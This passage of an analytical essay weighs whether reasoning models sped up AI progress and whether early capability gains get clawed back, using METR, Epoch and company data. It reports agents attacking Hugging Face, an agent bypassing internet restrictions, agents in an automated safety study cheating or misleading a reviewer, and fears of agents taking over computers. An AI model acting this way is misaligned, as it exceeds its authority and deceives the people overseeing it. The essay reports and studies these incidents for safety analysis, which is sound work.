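| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 5 to 19 minutes | 8.5 months |
| o1-preview to o3 (September 2024 to April 2025) | 22 to 91 minutes | 3.5 months |
| o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (April to 19 November 2025) | 91 to 162 minutes | 8.6 months |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 (April to 24 November 2025) | 91 to 289 minutes | 4.4 months |

Whether the data show clawback after o1 depends on one very uncertain measurement, METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. In the data available on 19 November 2025, time horizons had grown unusually fast for seven months after o1 and then returned to their earlier growth rate, which looked like a clear case of clawback. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 five days later, and including it removes most of the slowdown. METR's range for that model runs from less than two hours to more than 20.

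The table also shows that o1-preview was only a small improvement on this measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 19 minutes without reasoning training, and its October 2024 version surpassed o1-preview by reaching 30 minutes.

More recent measurements don't settle the matter, because the best models can now do nearly every task in METR's test. At that point, a small change in a model's score moves the time horizon estimate a long way. The longest estimate was roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia's visual explainer, but METR flags anything above 16 hours as less reliable. It would therefore be hard to tell whether an apparent slowdown or acceleration in 2026 was real or came from the test's shortage of difficult tasks.

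### A second acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence for late 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and had access to internal data and to results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

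That earlier period already includes the first year of reasoning models. So if METR is right, growth at Anthropic sped up again after the jump rather than slowing.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by helping Anthropic's researchers rather than by working alone. This is one of the feedback effects AI Impacts lists. The agents that help with research were developed from the first reasoning models, so if those models had come later, the help probably would have too. In that case, part of o1's effect has grown over time rather than being clawed back.

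There are several reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The central figure, 1.9 times, comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR also noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look higher by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4.

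Part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with other developers, which may be one reason for the lower figure. On Epoch's public scores, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). From then to Claude Fable 5, it rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. But the best score from any developer rose at a steady 15 points a year throughout. Anthropic was 3 points behind the leader in September 2025 and had taken the lead by June 2026.

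Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models matter most. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) He accepts that the released models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. If he is right, public scores will show a change in the rate of progress only some months after it happens, so the steady public trend up to the summer of 2026 is weak evidence about the autumn.

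Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered without much thought and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's overall speed. The result still fits the bottleneck argument. If researchers do some of their work many times faster but the company as a whole moves only twice as fast, something other than their speed at those tasks is limiting its progress.

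### Where the money went

Christiano's main worry about his argument was that better agents would attract investment to AI as a whole. Extra spending on chip production speeds up the slowest part of the process, so a large enough increase in investment could cancel the later slowdown his argument predicts.

Revenue grew faster after reasoning models arrived. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd puts the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times so far in 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, which makes better models that earn more revenue.

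But total revenue growth can speed up even if no company's growth does. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If those rates stayed fixed at 3.5-fold and tenfold, the companies' combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold in a year when Anthropic started with 10% of it, and 6.8-fold when Anthropic started with half. Anthropic's rising share could therefore explain most of the apparent acceleration.

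It is also hard to say how much of the spending was a response to reasoning models. Companies had been building data centres rapidly since ChatGPT, and revenue more than tripled in 2024, when reasoning models were on sale for less than four months. Capital spending takes time to become usable computing power, so chips that came into use in 2025 often reflect decisions made before o1. Reasoning models probably strengthened the case for later orders, because they gave companies a use for more chips after training. If so, their full effect on progress is yet to come, and it will work against any slowdown.

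### A world without o1

Clawback means that progress is slower than it would have been at the same date if the method had come later, not that it is slower than before. None of these records includes that hypothetical case, and nobody can observe it, but Epoch's trend lines show how different it could have been.

Suppose nobody had trained a reasoning model until September 2025, a year after o1. At the old rate, the best score would have reached about 139 by then, compared with about 151 on the actual trend. What happened next would depend on how well developers could catch up:

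| After a year's delay | Score in September 2026 | Distance behind the actual trend |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developers catch up completely | 166 | None |
| They get the same jump as in 2024, then the same faster pace | 158 | 6½ months |
| They get the same jump, but a slower pace (10 points a year) because investment is lower | 154 | 10 months |

(The actual trend, extended slightly beyond Epoch's data, reaches about 166 in September 2026.)

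If developers would have caught up completely, o1 did not make progress arrive any sooner in the long run. But catching up would have required a gain of 27 points in a year, nearly twice the actual trend of 14, and supporters of early search want to avoid that kind of surprise. In the middle case, having the method a year early put the field only six and a half months ahead, because ordinary models would have kept improving in the meantime. This is close to Christiano's guess that half of an early gain is later lost, but it depends on assuming that the method adds the same jump and the same pace whenever it arrives.

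In all three cases, the world with o1 has the same jump in 2024, followed by gains of about 14 points a year. A steady trend after o1 is therefore compatible with any amount of clawback, from none to full. It is stronger evidence against the simpler story that o1 used up most of the easy gains and left the field waiting for something new.

A straight line on Epoch's index could also hide real acceleration or slowing, because the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the index. *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. Between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5, the best score on the index rose by about 12%, while the longest time horizon grew thirteenfold. The rise in the index can fairly be called steady, but progress may have seemed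 less steady to people whose work consists of tasks that take several hours.

### Why a slowdown may still be coming

Clawback might simply be late. One argument for this starts from how little computation developers put into reasoning training at first. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 took about 10% as much as pre-training did. For xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, it puts the figure somewhere between 10% and 100%. When the share is small, a developer can increase it tenfold without making the whole project much more expensive:

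| Reinforcement learning, compared with pre-training | Total computation (pre-training = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| The same amount | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 times as much | 11 | 5.5 times |

The first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning require relatively little additional computation, but the third requires much more. If the computation available for training grows 2.6-fold a year, as computing capacity recently has, a developer needs about 21 months to have enough for the third increase. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as computation in general. This is another form of Christiano's "dry tinder", in which a neglected method grows very quickly until it is no longer neglected.

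Progress in leading models did not slow on Epoch's index in the year after July 2025. This counts against the argument, because progress should have slowed if xAI had really used up the easy increases by then. Other developers may still have had room for such increases, since Grok 4 was unusual, or better pre-training and AI-assisted research may have made up the difference.

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning yields little information for the compute it uses, because even a long chain of thought earns only a pass or a fail. The problem gets worse as developers train on longer tasks. If a task takes a million tokens rather than 10,000, each result requires at least 100 times as much compute. Developers can reduce the problem by checking parts of the work along the way. Ord also notes that much of the gain from reasoning models comes from longer chains of thought, which use extra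 compute every time the model is run. He expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. This conflicts with Ord's forecast, at least for most of 2027. But Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

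A slowdown in 2027 would count as clawback, and so support Christiano's argument, only if developers slowed down because they had already made the improvements that would otherwise still have been available. If the cause were a shortage of electricity or investors losing patience, the slowdown might have happened even without o1.

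## Whether a year gained later is worth more than a year lost now

Early work on search loses time now, and only part of it is regained later. If half of each lost day is regained, as Christiano guessed for agents, early work breaks even only if a later day is worth two present ones. In 2023, people could only guess whether later time would be worth that much. Since then, AI agents have caused security incidents and started to do some safety research, so there is now some evidence of how people use that later time.

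### Why later time might be worth more

In his comment on Conjecture's essay, Christiano guessed that most of the safety community's work in 2023 was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. If that ratio applied to time in general, getting back only a tenth of each lost day would be enough to break even.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument after the incidents of summer 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because it was unclear how anyone would have used the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people very well. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that an extra year or two of alignment work before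 models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to use the time partly for testing and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Amodei has an interest in believing that building models quickly in 2023 did little harm, since his company was doing it. But the same reasoning is now inconvenient for him, because it implies that Anthropic should be reluctant to further shorten the time before advanced AI arrives.

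A later day may also produce more safety research, if AI systems can do it alongside people. And if governments respond mainly to what AI can already do, as Christiano expected, officials will probably make better use of a day in 2026 than of a day in 2023.

### Why it might be worth less

The argument that a year gained later is worth more than a year lost now assumes that lessons from today's systems will still apply to dangerous ones. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* illustrates this with an example in which capability rises from 0 to 10 points. If it rises one point at a time, researchers get longer with strong models than if it stays at 0 and then jumps to 10. But the extra time helps only if danger begins near 10, rather than at 7 or 2, and if what researchers learn from the harmless models remains true of the dangerous ones.

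Companies may also waste the time by competing. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A company with a three-month lead loses half of it by stopping for six weeks. Greater awareness of the danger could make this worse. A commenter replying to Christiano in 2023 said some people who became interested in AI risk had ended up advancing capabilities faster.

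Nate Soares was more pessimistic that year in his comments on Ajeya Cotra's survey about measuring what models can do. He didn't think anybody had a workable plan for when people realise that dangerous capabilities have arrived. He expected developers either to carry on into disaster, perhaps by training their models against the tools that researchers use to understand them, or to see that they were in deep trouble and slow down sharply. If they slowed down, they would need a different route to advanced AI, possibly one as different as emulating human brains.

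Soares therefore preferred to put hard limits on the current kind of AI immediately and start work on alternatives. He thought tests could help people set and enforce those limits, but he didn't expect people to use them that way. If he is right, extra time after a warning is worth little, because nobody knows what to do with it.

### Safety research by AI agents

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI could do some of this safety research. The three worked within a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In April that year, Anthropic had published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which examined whether language models could help to align themselves.

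Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Four other agents first surveyed the published research.
2. Each research agent picked a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
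3. A monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent used its method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents shared their scores and code, then tried again.

The score was the share of the gap that the model closed between its original result and a perfect one. A model that went from 40% to 85% on a test would have closed three-quarters of the gap. The program combined several tests so that failing to improve on any one of them reduced the whole score to zero.

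Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

A further experiment was closer to the case safety researchers care about, in which a weaker AI has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was aligning, scoring 156 on Epoch AI's index against 158, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well a much weaker AI would do.

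### What the comparison with people leaves out

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

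For deception, Anthropic's headline figures are 85% of the gap for the agents and 20% for the people. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average of the *best* method from each of several runs, while the second is an average of the proposals of all six people who worked on deception. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller advantage.

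The agents could also test an idea, look at the score and improve it, while the people couldn't test anything. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and choosing the highest of that many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that people choose the tests, agents look for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

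Cost explains less of the agents' advantage than the hourly rates suggest. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. But running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips used to train the models, while eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200.

The check that training hadn't damaged the models' general abilities could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The methods therefore passed, even though the models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but a few had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan.

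The agents also depended heavily on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a technique published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4%, though this comparison rests on single runs. Several of the tests also date from 2023 and 2024. A day of safety research in 2026 was therefore so productive partly because of work people had done in years when, on Amodei's account, extra time was of little use, and losing some of those earlier days would have made the later ones less valuable.

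It is also unclear whether automation helps safety research more than capabilities research. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and existing tests could score the result. But some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and new kinds of failure have no test. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. METR has found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the two effects cancel out, as Christiano expected.

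### What companies did after the summer incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

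Companies learned about the problem from the incidents, not their tests. Anthropic admitted in an assessment of its own incidents that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, but still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had responded by stopping reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

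On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that the company then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authority.

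Before any of this happened, in February 2026, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is strong evidence that competition reduces the value of time gained later, since a pledge to stop matters most when models are becoming dangerous and rivals are close.

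Anthropic has nevertheless delayed some models to its own disadvantage. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei later said the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### What has happened since October

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. It had also adopted a 14-day waiting period during which it won't use a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use the model for safety research.

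The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay to pre-training and that the company will extend it if necessary. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the count doesn't show how serious they were. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities research. Amodei has asked what anyone would do with extra time, and Anthropic's use of the delay is an answer.

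Outsiders can't easily check how much time Anthropic gained because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. But the delay was probably real, since Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The company also kept releasing other models, including two on 9 November.

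The 14-day wait gains much less time than it seems to. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that it would gain at most 6 × 14 = 84 days over six generations of models. This limit assumes that all progress stops during each wait, but in practice researchers can keep using the previous model. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one. Each wait then gains only about 2.3 days, or two weeks over all six generations.

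| Response | What came before it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | The July attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI pauses work with tools on its best models | Further incidents | No end date announced at the start |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Delays public use, but not necessarily research |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |
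| Anthropic waits before using new models in research | Faster progress, partly due to AI | At most 14 days per model |

OpenAI's pauses followed harm, whereas the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay came before any known harm from those models, though Amodei gave the July attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Supporters of early search could fairly count this as a success, because they hoped people would meet small problems before large ones and respond to them. But most of these responses gained only weeks, and some of that time may be lost if developers catch up afterwards. Delaying a public release gains the least time, since a company can still use the unreleased model to develop the next one.

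Anthropic also sped up during the same period. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that METR's staff were still examining Anthropic's accelerating progress when Amodei published his first essay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

### Whether anyone now has a plan

Governments have responded cautiously. On 29 September, 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump had rejected the idea of a slowdown, and Alberto reports in *The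 AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

Christiano was therefore right that visible capabilities get governments' attention, but that attention hasn't yet led to much restraint. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He now wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Tech Trenches notes that the proposal had no bill text, sponsor or committee. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of a very large disaster.

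Outside evaluation has improved a good deal since Cotra's survey. She now works at METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The review appeared in November, nearly four months after the date of those models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Cotra thought the threshold now looked crossed.

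It is still unclear what should happen after such a warning. In the November essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would recognise this. Mowshowitz also thinks AI companies have given outside evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI said in its own statement on 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. According to Tech Trenches, the statement gives no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

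Soares's objection has therefore held up fairly well, though not completely. Companies now have some plans for responding to warnings, and they have occasionally stopped work. But these pauses were brief, and none led to the large slowdown or change of approach that he thought companies would need.

### How the answer changes with the date

With *c*, the share of each lost day that comes back, held at 0.5, the value of accelerating by one day is −1 + 0.5 × *v*. The sign depends on *v*, the value of a later day compared with a present one, and *v* depends partly on how much later the day comes back. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of a day doubles every year:

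| Value of a later day (*v*) | How much later it must come back | Net value in present days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | No later | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 7 months | −0.25 |
| 2 | 12 months | 0 |
| 2.5 | 16 months | +0.25 |
| 3 | 19 months | +0.5 |

On these assumptions, losing a day in late 2023 and regaining half a day in late 2026 would have been worthwhile, because three doublings make *v* equal to 8 and the net value +3. Some evidence supports a high *v* over that period, at least for technical research, since researchers in 2026 could study failures that earlier models weren't capable of. The evidence is weaker for government and company policy, where much of the response was brief or voluntary.

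The same trade looks much worse at the end of 2026. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts AI that can develop its own successors less than a year away. If extra time stops being useful at that point, a day lost now must be regained less than a year later to be of any use, so *v* stays below 2 and the trade is a net loss. Someone who expects another ten years of gradual progress can still hope for a higher *v*.

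The formula also applies to pauses, with the signs reversed. A one-day pause is worth 1 − *c* × *v*, because it gains a day now and loses part of one later, when progress catches up. If *c* is 0.5, the pause is worth +0.5 days when later time is as valuable as present time, and −0.5 days when it is three times as valuable. Amodei can therefore say, without contradicting himself, that slowing down made little sense in 2023 but is worthwhile now, if the most valuable time has already begun.
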